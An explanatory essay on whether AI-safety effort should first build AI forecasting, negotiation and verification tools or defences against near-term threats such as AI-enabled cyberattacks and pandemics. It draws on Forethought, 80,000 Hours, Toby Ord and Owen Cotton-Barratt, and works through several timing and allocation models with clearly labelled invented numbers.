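# Should AI tools for forecasting and coordination be built before defences against the nearest threats?

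## What do the two orderings put first?

Advanced AI may make some disasters more likely, including large cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and the loss of human control over AI. AI can also help people guard against these disasters, and a small field of researchers, engineers and funders wants to build the protective tools early. Some of them would start with tools that help people forecast, reason and negotiate, because better judgement would improve every later decision. Others would start with defences against the dangers that may arrive soonest, above all cyberattacks and pandemics.

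A team with enough money, engineers and computing power for one project in the coming year could build an assistant for governments that forecasts how a crisis is likely to develop and searches for terms that rival states would accept. Or it could build a system that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, lists hospitals among the infrastructure that now depends on code, and warns that the effort needed to attack that code is changing faster than anyone can track. A hospital is safer as soon as its software is repaired, whatever anyone else decides. The repair system would do nothing about a pandemic or an arms race, but the government assistant might help with both if officials consulted it and then acted.

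### Three kinds of tool

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely. One example is a forecaster. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, outlines a version in *Design sketches* (2026). A user types an ordinary question about the future, and the system turns it into several questions precise enough to check later, looks up how often similar events have happened, and returns probabilities with an explanation. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes another example, a reliability tracker, which shows a reader how well a speaker's past statements on a topic have held up.

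Coordination tools are AI systems that help parties reach and keep agreements. Lizka Vaintrob, a Forethought researcher, describes a negotiation tool in which every party has its own AI delegate, with a record of what the party wants and what it is willing to disclose. The delegates work through far more proposals than human negotiators have time for, and each human then accepts or rejects the result. Her other example is verification. Two states may both want to limit some use of computing power without showing each other their data centres. An AI inspector could examine one state's records, report to the other only whether the limit had held, and then be reset to a version saved before the inspection.

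Threat-specific defences, such as the hospital repair system, are measures against one named danger. Some, such as a stockpile of masks, need not involve AI.

### Why a few months can matter

Both camps rely on differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Effective Altruism Concepts traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Bostrom's 2019 definition, quoted in *Differential technological development*, calls for slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) emphasised relative timing, with low-emission energy as their model case, and named three sorts of technology worth advancing. Defensive technologies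 protect against a danger from elsewhere, safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. The approach works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

Effective Altruism Concepts also describes a broader, related idea called differential intellectual progress, which means improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before making further rapid technological progress. The case for starting with forecasting and negotiation tools comes fairly directly from this idea, while the case for starting with patches and masks is closer to Bostrom's original idea.

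Some invented numbers show how the timing works. Suppose attackers get a tool that reliably breaks into hospital systems in month 12, and that hospitals would, without the team's help, be running an equally good repair system in month 14. They are exposed for two months. If the team brings the repair system forward by three months, to month 11, the exposure disappears. Now suppose the repair system would otherwise have come in month 30. The same three months of speed-up cut the exposure from 18 months to 15, which is worth having but leaves the attackers well ahead. In general, if the attack arrives at $A$, the defence would have arrived at $D$, and extra effort brings it forward by $s$, the exposure is

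$$\max(0,\ D - s - A).$$

The counterfactual speed-up $s$ is how much sooner something arrives because of extra effort. $D$ is the date when hospitals start running the system, so it includes the adoption lag, which is the time between a tool working and its key users relying on it. A team that finishes its code early and then waits a year for hospital IT departments has not brought $D$ forward by much.

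Short delays in building defences matter more when AI is progressing quickly. In three months, AI might go from helping skilled attackers to making attacks possible without them, whereas in a slow-moving field a defence that was three months late would face much the same attack as one that was on time. Vaintrob makes the same point about coordination, arguing that if a set of treaty-negotiating tools is due for a large improvement next month, getting that improvement a month sooner could matter a great deal.

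The formula fits the government assistant less well, because a forecaster has no single attack as its deadline. It needs to be ready before the decisions it could improve, such as whether to sign a treaty or close a border, and nobody knows in advance which decisions will matter or when they will come. This makes the value of a three-month speed-up harder to estimate for the assistant than for the repair system, but doesn't reduce that value.

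### Forethought's roadmap

Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the fullest version of the programme in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). They sort the promising applications into epistemic, coordination-enabling and "risk-targeted" clusters. The risk-targeted cluster partly overlaps with threat-specific defences. It covers only AI applications, so it leaves out masks, and it includes automated AI safety research, which is easy to overlook in a debate about cyber and biological threats.

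The clusters also overlap. Information security counts as risk-targeted, but Forethought also expects it to make coordination easier, because developers have less reason to race if rivals cannot steal the strongest AI models. Monitoring whether anyone is building weapons counts as coordination, though a biosecurity specialist would probably call it a defence.

The clusters are based on a chain of three steps. People have to identify the challenges and the strategies that could meet them, coordinate on those strategies, and then carry them out. Forethought does not rank the clusters, and the chain describes what it takes to handle any one danger, not the order in which to build tools. The missing step differs between dangers. With flaws in hospital software, people already know the problem and mostly agree on the remedy, but they still need to carry it out. With a race between states to build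 stronger AI, plenty of people can describe the problem, but agreement is scarce. Vaintrob has said that she wants more work on which tools should come first, especially from people with expertise in particular fields. She also calls the risk-targeted group "a cop-out cluster", since it takes in whatever specialists on known dangers would like to automate, but she finds it promising partly because those specialists are already there to use the tools.

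Forethought argues that one group can speed up these tools without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application usually requires broad agreement, because a rival can build what others hold back. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that speeding up useful tools makes fewer enemies, but that slowing down risky AI should still be part of the strategy. To speed up a tool, a group can collect specialised training data, write tests that developers then compete on, build software around an existing model so that it does one job well, persuade companies to give a problem more computing power, or remove obstacles to adoption. Vaintrob recalls an estimate from the research group Epoch that improvements made to a model after training could be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used to train it. If that is even roughly right,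 a small team can get well ahead of the general trend for a while.

Forethought thinks the available speed-up may be only weeks or a few months for applications that are obviously profitable or fashionable, but many months or even years for those with weak commercial incentives. The next general model could also make the specialised work obsolete, but Forethought argues that a temporary lead is still valuable if it comes at a critical time.

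People who build the wrong thing are equally free to act alone. Coordination tools could help a small clique take power, and tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. By April 2026 Forethought's own researchers were more guarded on this point. In *Defense-favoured coordination tech*, Cotton-Barratt, Sourbut and colleagues (2026) call generic acceleration of such tools "somewhat fraught" and say they are not yet confident which parts of the area are best. A team that picks the government assistant therefore still has to decide which assistant to build.

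At the end of the roadmap, Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of those working on existential risk should focus on accelerating AI applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications become a big deal. Vaintrob later described the 30% as "a loose number", and guessed that it meant at least a fivefold increase. The share covers all three clusters together, so someone who automates vaccine research counts towards it as much as someone who builds a forecaster. Accepting the 30% therefore doesn't settle which project the team should pick.

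### Four things that can come first

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "first", which can refer to money, people, computing power or deployment. These are nearly the same for the one-project team, because everything it has goes into a single project, but a funder or a whole field could spend the most money on one kind of work and deploy the other first.

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. She expects that within a few years most of it might go to AI computing instead. She is thinking of what she calls crunch time, a possibly short period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but is not yet uncontrollable. Society would then need to turn as much AI labour as possible towards protection. She would start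 with alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend), which she treats as the foundation for the rest. Cyber defence and biodefence follow, and then better collective decision-making, which she considers more speculative. A funder could agree with that order for computing power and still divide its salary money differently.

The projects also need people with different skills. A machine-learning engineer who could build a forecaster may not be the right person to design a mask factory, and a mechanical engineer may be of little help in building a forecaster.

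Deployment differs most from the others because of lead time, which is the time from deciding to build a defence to having it in working use. If a mask stockpile takes 36 months and a forecaster takes nine (again, invented figures), a funder who pays for the masks today and starts the forecaster two years later will have the forecaster in use in month 33 and the masks in month 36. Two advisers could recommend this schedule and describe it as opposite orderings, one because the masks were funded first and the other because the forecaster was deployed first.

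The stated positions are milder than the names of the two camps suggest. In December 2025 Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) leaned towards having epistemic infrastructure early. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* rates work on such tools below the organisation's top priorities, which include engineered pandemics. Cotra advised some generalists to move into biosecurity in a short forum post in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Ajeya, 2025). Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biological risk, presents stronger biological defences as the most robust of three responses, ahead of limits on access and guardrails on AI models. Neither Cotra nor Moulange was comparing biosecurity with forecasting or negotiation tools. Cotra was weighing it against AI safety and policy work, and Moulange was weighing ways to reduce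 a single risk.

| Who | Leans towards | "First" in what sense | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | All three clusters, unranked | People | Strongly for the whole programme; no view on order within it |
| Forethought, December 2025 | Epistemic tools | Deployment | Tentatively |
| 80,000 Hours | Its top-priority problems, engineered pandemics among them | People | Mildly; it would welcome a few hundred people on decision-making tools and says it may be underrating them |
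| Cotra, in her 2025 post | Biosecurity | People, at the current margin | "Probably", while rating AI risk as much larger overall |
| Cotra, speaking to 80,000 Hours | Alignment, then a mix of defences and decision-making tools | Computing power, at crunch time | Firmly on alignment, loosely on the rest |
| Moulange, in Wiblin's summary | Biological defences | Not specified | Firmly, but only among responses to biological risk |

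## Why might forecasting and negotiation tools come first?

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both see promise in tools that help people reason and agree. The general argument below for building those tools early roughly combines their reasons with some older work on the timing of effort. No single author defends all of it in this form.

1. Many dangers lie ahead, and nobody has identified all of them.
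2. Most large failures happen because people misread their situation or fail to reach an agreement that would have suited everyone.
3. A tool that makes such mistakes rarer helps against every danger, including the ones nobody has foreseen.
4. Help of that kind does more good the sooner it arrives.

So forecasting and negotiation tools should come early enough to affect how people handle everything else.

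### Where disasters come from

The easiest part of the case to accept is that many dangers lie ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "grand challenges" that very advanced AI could bring in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare might matter morally. Any current list is probably incomplete, too. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but its account of the problem mainly concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the ranking. It had previously covered similar ground only as an "emerging challenge". People who had spent those nine years building defences only against misaligned AI and pandemics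 would have had little to offer against power grabs.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about misreading and failed agreement, which is more contestable. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Nearly all powerful people would hate a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. He reasons the same way about human extinction, since almost nobody in power wants it and he strongly suspects that the majority could stop the exceptions. These are one researcher's judgements, and even by his estimate, much of the takeover risk might remain if everyone understood it.

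80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that when leaders choose war over a less harmful settlement, the cause is often difficulty in sharing information or in making reliable commitments. In an invented example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 to either of them. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. But if A wrongly puts its chance at 90%, it expects 80 from a war. B will concede no more than 70, so they fight. A forecaster that A trusted could prevent this war by bringing A's estimate below 80%. If A's estimate is right but A doubts that B will still honour the division next year, a better forecast would not help, and the two states would need a way to check compliance.

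This account fits wars and arms races better than deliberate attacks. Someone who releases an engineered virus may not have misjudged anything, and no negotiation tool will find terms that satisfy them. Better judgement helps only indirectly, by leading governments to prepare in time. Some disagreements would also remain however clearly people thought. The forum essay *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* suggests that better collective reasoning and coordination might deserve a higher priority than technical work on alignment, but it acknowledges that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for the chance that faster medical research saves them or their families.

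### How much is general help worth?

Some simple arithmetic shows what the "helps with everything" claim needs. Let $R$ be the total risk that still lies ahead when people start using a general tool, and let the tool remove a fraction $g$ of it. A threat-specific defence removes a larger fraction $d$ of one danger, whose risk is $r$. The general tool prevents more harm when

$$gR > dr.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that five dangers each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that $R$ is about 20%. A tool that cuts every danger by a tenth removes two percentage points of risk, and so does a defence that halves one of the five. If there is also a sixth danger that nobody has thought of, the tool does more, because it reduces that danger too and the defence does not. However, if the first danger strikes before anyone is using the tool, the tool can reduce only the other four, so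 $R$ falls to 16% and a defence against the first danger would have done more.

Nobody has measured $g$, and it surely differs from one danger to another. For flaws in hospital software, where the remedy is already known, it may be close to zero. One commenter on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* questioned whether the benefit would materialise, arguing that someone who heard about the internet in 1980 would have expected it to transform coordination and decision-making, but it made things both better and worse. The author agreed that current AI models would have the same mixed effect by default, but thought that AI might be easier to steer because a few companies control it, and because much of the benefit comes from informing a small number of powerful decision makers. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the argument, because the tools now have to reach those few people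 rather than improve everyone's decisions.

### Ord on early and late work

The idea that general help should come early predates the present tools. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when a unit of work on existential risk does the most good.

One reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later learn that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

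Four effects pull the other way:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether the current direction is right and changing it if not. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or a more efficient organisation. An early gain has more years of use.
- **Growth** means spending labour now to have more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours later on.
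- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Extra workers at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

He concluded that the coming decade should focus more on "meta-level" work on direction, capacity and growth, and the decades after it more on "object-level" research on specific risks. He thought research on specific risks in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have had ten times as much.

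Ord had people's careers and organisations in mind, but AI tools fit his scheme fairly well. An AI forecaster helps with course setting, and a ministry that learns to use one well has improved itself. Forecasters also have some serial depth, since they can build a track record only as fast as the events they predict take place. The fit is weaker on upkeep, because a tool that the next general model makes obsolete isn't a lasting improvement in Ord's sense, though its users' habits and trust may outlast it.

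Ord's dates fit less well. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, relying on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. The decade he set aside for meta-level work ended in 2024, so on his schedule the emphasis should already be moving to specific risks. The nearsightedness argument also gives little reason to delay work on a threat that is close and clear in form, such as repairing hospital software today.

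Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) gives a newer estimate, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He sees a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord concludes that people working on AI risk probably underrate such slow projects, which strengthens the case for building institutions around forecasting and negotiation. But he notes that direct work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

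At the end of his 2014 essay, Ord added another reason for early work on specific risks, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's roadmap. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive, more people will work on it each year, and each additional person achieves less than the one before. An extra person's work is therefore worth more if the danger arrives early, when few people have worked on it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 person-years of work come before an early arrival and 50,000 before a late one, and that each doubling of the total brings the same gain. An extra person-year now is then worth 50 times as much if the danger comes early. Even if the chance of that is only 20%, the early case accounts for more than 90% of the extra person-year's expected value. Hedging against an early arrival is at least as strong a reason to build defences early as to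 build forecasting tools early.

### Which change comes first?

Forethought took up the question of order again in December 2025, arguing that people planning for AI tend to skip ahead to the biggest challenges, such as agentic superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people and pursues goals on its own. By the time those challenges arrive, earlier changes may have altered who holds power and what tools people have. It illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

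| Path | What happens | What Forethought would then favour |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and a world much like today's suddenly faces superintelligence | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up many industries and most research; some people grow very rich, many lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to handle human-level agents | Technical and legal frameworks for such agents, and a healthy balance of power among people |
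| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and more capable systems later join that infrastructure | Measuring which tools deserve trust, guarding against manipulation, and laying the groundwork for ambitious coordination |

Forethought now believes that AI could reshape how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like agentic superintelligence appears. It argues that today's systems already seem close to what such a change would need, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. It also considers the silent path unusually dangerous. If the order is not yet fixed, extra work on epistemic and coordination tools might move the world off that path, so that people have better foresight and better ways of agreeing when superintelligence arrives.

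It then gives reasons to work on whichever change comes soonest. Only people working now can work on the early changes, while people in later years can still work on the later ones. Attention to AI will probably grow, and AI systems may eventually do so much of the research on later problems that work done on them today makes little difference. Near changes are also easier to predict, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness.

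This argument for epistemic tools has the same form as the argument for defending against the nearest threats. Both rest on the premise that we should start with what arrives soonest, so the disagreement is about what that will be. Forethought's list of possible early changes includes widespread access to dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons and cyberattacks. If that access spreads before AI changes how people reason, the same premise favours starting with software patches and pathogen detection. Forethought says it is more confident that the order matters than it is about its guess at the order. It also warns that the earliest changes will tend to be small, and that some later changes need early preparation.

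### Postponing every threat at once

Negotiation and verification tools offer something that a forecaster can't provide alone, because an agreement to slow AI development could delay many dangers together. In the earlier formula for exposure, a defence brings forward its own date $D$ by $s$ months, which helps against one threat. An agreement that delays the arrival date $A$ by $p$ months changes the exposure to

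$$\max(0,\ D - s - (A + p)),$$

and it does so for every threat that depends on AI systems nobody has built yet, whether or not anyone has identified it. Forethought gives agreement to "go slow enough" for justified confidence in safety as its example of something valuable that local incentives can prevent.

Ord thinks such a deal is more plausible than people assume. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and that the main obstacle is verification. He complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. His favourite precedent for verification is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers. Somebody proposed sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling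 the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. For AI, Ord suggests that the two countries could destroy chips on a like-for-like basis, inspect sites in person, or use chips that report their own location.

The bomber story is better evidence for agreements than for AI tools to reach them, since sawing up the aircraft did not require AI. AI might find comparable schemes faster, or inspect a data centre without leaking its secrets. But Ord expects agreement to become more likely mainly because increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible. If he is right, a lack of better negotiation tools may not be the main obstacle.

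A slowdown can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, so attackers would keep the capabilities those models already give them. It might also delay defences that depend on further AI progress. If $D$ moves back by the same $p$ months as $A$, the exposure doesn't change. A slowdown helps most when a defence depends more on calendar time than on better AI, as a mask factory does. Ord sees other risks in a moratorium, because computing power could accumulate and many developers could gather just below the limit, ready to race if it were lifted.

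### The case for a few hundred people

80,000 Hours accepts much of this general argument in its September 2025 profile, written by Zershaaneh Qureshi, but it asks for only a few hundred people and marks the area "sometimes recommended". It is cautious mostly because the field has few jobs, nobody is sure which projects will prove useful, and some of the work could do harm. If the first few hundred people succeed, they could prepare the field for others.

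The 80,000 Hours ranking is weaker evidence against the general argument than it looks. AI takeover, AI-enabled concentration of power and pandemics are at the top of the list, and decision-making tools are further down, in a group of emerging issues. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by where one more person would usually make the most difference, given how many already work on each, and it is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in places. In its site menu, "catastrophic AI misuse" is in the same group as the decision tools, and cyberattacks have no entry of their own in either group. In June 2025, three months before the profile appeared, 80,000 Hours removed improving institutional decision-making from the ranking, along with other "meta" problems. It said that it had always struggled to rank work that helps with every problem against the problems themselves, and that its own strategy is "meta"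 too.

80,000 Hours also considers whether these tools would hasten dangerous AI. Better forecasting might improve an AI system's planning, which it counts among the more worrying capabilities, and new products could attract more investment. It replies that a few small projects add very little to the billions of dollars companies already spend, and that builders can choose safer applications, such as fact-checking. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would have very little net effect on the pace of AI, since they might add to the excitement but would also draw talented people away from core AI research. Tools that automate research are a harder case, because progress there could spill over into AI research itself.

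### Would companies build the tools anyway?

The strongest objection is that companies may build good forecasting tools anyway. Large companies are already improving their models' reasoning, and they can sell good forecasts. If a company would release an equally good forecaster a little later, a charitable team improves only the decisions that people make during its lead. If the invented 20% total risk is spread evenly over ten years, a three-month lead covers half a percentage point of it. A tool that removes a tenth of the risk in those three months saves 0.05 points, compared with the two points that it seemed to save before. The same reduction applies to threat-specific defences that a company would have sold anyway.

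80,000 Hours offers two replies. The first is that a short lead can have lasting effects. An early project may attract investment or produce knowledge that speeds up the next tool, and waiting for companies might mean that good tools arrive only after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The second is to build tools the market neglects. Traders will pay for financial forecasts, but far fewer customers will pay for other forecasts or for help with ethical reasoning.

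Forethought had already split the objection into three parts. Companies may fill the best opportunities at once, they may cut back where a charity steps in, leaving total effort unchanged, and later AI may reproduce the work at almost no cost. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, which is long enough for a well-timed lead to matter. A verification system that lets two states sign a lasting treaty in March has had its effect even if a company releases a better one in June. An ordinary forecast has no such lasting effect unless someone uses it to make a hard-to-reverse decision.

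These replies work better for some tools than for others. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) says that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, so general forecasters are among the weaker candidates for charitable effort. It also says, with fair confidence, that developers could build several other highly useful epistemic tools with today's models but haven't. Within forecasting, it suggests training models on text from before a strict cut-off date. Researchers could then ask such a model about later years and score its answers immediately, instead of waiting ten years to check a ten-year forecast. Finnveden recommended early work on the same idea in 2024, partly because a developer has to commit to it before a large training run begins. His general rule was to avoid building what others will build better.

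The objection is therefore weakest against tools with few paying customers, such as treaty verification, and strongest against the general-purpose forecaster that best fits the "improves every later decision" argument. Forethought also advises people to choose work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input or experiments on biological time-scales. A team following that advice could work on building a government's trust in a forecaster or, just as easily, on vaccine research.

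## Why might defences against the earliest threats come first?

Defences such as software patches, pathogen detection and masks might come first because they do little good if they arrive after the attack. An early catastrophe can also wreck the institutions that would have used better judgement later on. Only people working now can prepare for the next threat, and they can see it more clearly than later ones, which many other people will have time to prepare for. On this view, a team with one project should start with the threat that will arrive soonest.

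### What a late defence is worth

The harm from a late defence depends on how soon someone uses a new means of attack. Suppose that once an attack becomes possible, there is a fixed chance each month that it causes a disaster, until a defence is running. At 2% a month, an 18-month gap carries a risk of about 30%. Cutting the gap to 15 months lowers the risk by about four percentage points, and closing a three-month gap completely lowers it by about six, so a three-month speed-up still helps a good deal even when a team will be late anyway. At 50% a month, closing a three-month gap removes a risk of almost 88%, while cutting an 18-month gap to 15 makes almost no difference, because the disaster will almost certainly have happened by then.

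Many attacks also happen repeatedly. If criminals break into hospitals one at a time, a repair system that arrives late still protects the hospitals they haven't reached. Calling a late defence "worth little" is accurate for a single, irreversible disaster that happens soon after it becomes possible, but it is too strong for most cyberattacks.

Preventing an early catastrophe does no more to secure the long-term future than preventing an equally likely later one, even though an early catastrophe would close off everything after it. Suppose civilisation faces five dangers in turn, each with a 4% chance of ending it. The chance of surviving all five is $0.96^5$, or about 82%. Removing either the first danger or the last raises that to about 85%, because surviving the first secures the long-term future only if people also survive the rest. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and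 the time of perils*, used more elaborate models to reach a related result, that very high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it across a range of assumptions.

The order matters more if an early catastrophe would leave the survivors less able to handle later dangers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises the possibility that a disaster that killed billions of people would leave the survivors with less democracy, less cooperation and less openness to new moral ideas. The order also matters because work on the first danger can't be delayed the way work on the last can, and most of the deadline argument's strength comes from this difference.

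### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned the asymmetry into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. The paper gives the full version of the argument that Ord, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had added to the end of his 2014 essay.

The formula compares two versions of one danger. In the early version, $S$, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the late version, $L$, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. Almost everyone at the time thought $L$ much more likely. Cotton-Barratt asked whether an extra unit of safety work would still do more good if it were aimed at $S$. Someone preparing for $S$ might try to work out how to give an AI the right goals, and might assume a particular kind of AI to save time, while someone preparing for $L$ might persuade students to enter the field.

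Three quantities decide the answer for a problem $X$:

- $p(X)$ is the probability that people will have to face the problem.
- $n(X)$ is the relevance of work done now, compared with work done once the problem is close. It is lower for distant problems, because of the effect that Ord called nearsightedness.
- $r(X)$ is the total amount of relevant work, past and future, that the problem will receive before people need the solution.

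The value of an extra unit of work is $v(X) = p(X) \times m(X)$, where $m(X)$ is the chance that the extra unit makes the difference between solving the problem and failing. Estimating $m$ is the hard part when nobody has solved the problem before.

In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt had proposed a way to do this when people can't even guess the difficulty to within a factor of ten. Suppose the problem has a hidden threshold, so that any smaller amount of work achieves nothing and that amount solves it completely. Suppose also that the threshold lies somewhere between $x$ and $y$ units of work, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance of having solved the problem after $z$ units is then

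$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)},$$

and the chance that one more unit solves it is the derivative,

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}.$$

For example, if the threshold lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 person-years, going from 100 person-years to 200 adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds the same amount but takes a hundred times as much work, so each extra person-year adds a hundredth as much. With logarithmic returns like these, the marginal value of work is proportional to $1/r$.

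Work done now may be only partly relevant, so $m(X)$ is proportional to $n(X)/r(X)$. Putting this into $v(X)$ for both versions and dividing gives

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

The last ratio is upside down compared with the others, because more work on a problem makes each extra unit worth less. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute, and the medians give

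$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3.$$

The researchers estimated that the late version was four to five times as likely as the early one, but they expected it to receive ten times as much work. They also thought that current work was somewhat better matched to the early version. They therefore estimated that an extra unit of work on the early version was worth about three times as much as one on the late version.

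### When present work attracts future work

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so he also modelled the opposite extreme, in which past work drives all future growth and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. In that model, if someone adds 1% to the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on.

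With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is ten years away or fifty. The extra decades of work on the late problem no longer dilute the contribution. The only remaining difference is how much effort it takes to add 1%, which is proportional to $h(X)$, the work people have already done. The formula becomes

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)},$$

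and the medians give $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$. On this model, work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt noted that endless exponential growth is probably unrealistic and favours the late problem. He had built the two models to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

| Ratio | What it compares | Researchers' estimates | Median |
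|---|---|---|---|
| $p(S)/p(L)$ | Probability of facing each version | Eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7, after a discussion | 0.22 |
| $n(S)/n(L)$ | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| $r(L)/r(S)$ | Total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| $h(L)/h(S)$ | Work already done by 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

These numbers are weak evidence. At most eight people supplied each one, they all worked at the same institute, and their estimates are far apart. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate in each row and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt said that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. The first ratio, 0.22, is also out of date. Ord's 2026 median for transformative AI is 2038, only three years after the cut-off for "soon", so the early version is now much more likely relative to the late one than that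 ratio implies. The amounts of work have changed too, so the 3.3 can't simply be scaled up.

The formula is more useful than its output because it shows that an unlikely early problem can deserve more effort than a likely late one, mainly because less work will be done on the early problem before it arrives. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither version beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He thought the models weakly supported giving more attention to the early version. He suggested that people might neglect it anyway because they dislike looking foolish. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the effort will probably look like a waste.

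He also pointed out that when $r$ is uncertain, we should use the average of $1/r$, which can differ greatly from one divided by the average of $r$. Suppose a problem has an even chance of receiving 100 person-years of work or 10,000. The average is 5,050, which would make an extra person-year worth $1/5{,}050$. The average of $1/100$ and $1/10{,}000$ is about 25 times larger. Nearly all of the value comes from the case in which almost nobody else works on the problem, which favours working on dangers that the rest of the world might ignore.

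### From two versions of AI to three different dangers

Cotton-Barratt compared early AI with late AI, whereas the team with one project is comparing cyberattacks, pandemics and later AI risks. His appendix adapts the model to any two risks by adding a ratio that compares how widely the plausible difficulty of each problem is spread. He left this ratio out of the simple model because it is rarely large. For example, if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio is only two.

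Two other changes to the simple model matter more when it is applied to threats. The model treats early and late arrival of AI as alternatives, since AI can first reach human level only once. But a large cyberattack, a pandemic and a loss of control over AI could all happen, so a high probability for one is no reason to assign a low probability to another. The model also treats early and late arrival as equally bad, whereas an AI takeover would be far worse than a hospital break-in.

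The largest change is to $r$. In Cotton-Barratt's comparison, the early problem receives less work because there are fewer years to do it in. This holds for two versions of the same problem but can fail for two different problems. Cyberattacks, for example, may come soonest, but they are far from the most neglected danger. *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025), a projection by the research firm Gartner, put customers' spending on information security in 2026 at $244 billion. Even if only a hundredth of that were relevant to AI-enabled attacks, an extra $10 million would add just 0.4% to the relevant spending for that year.

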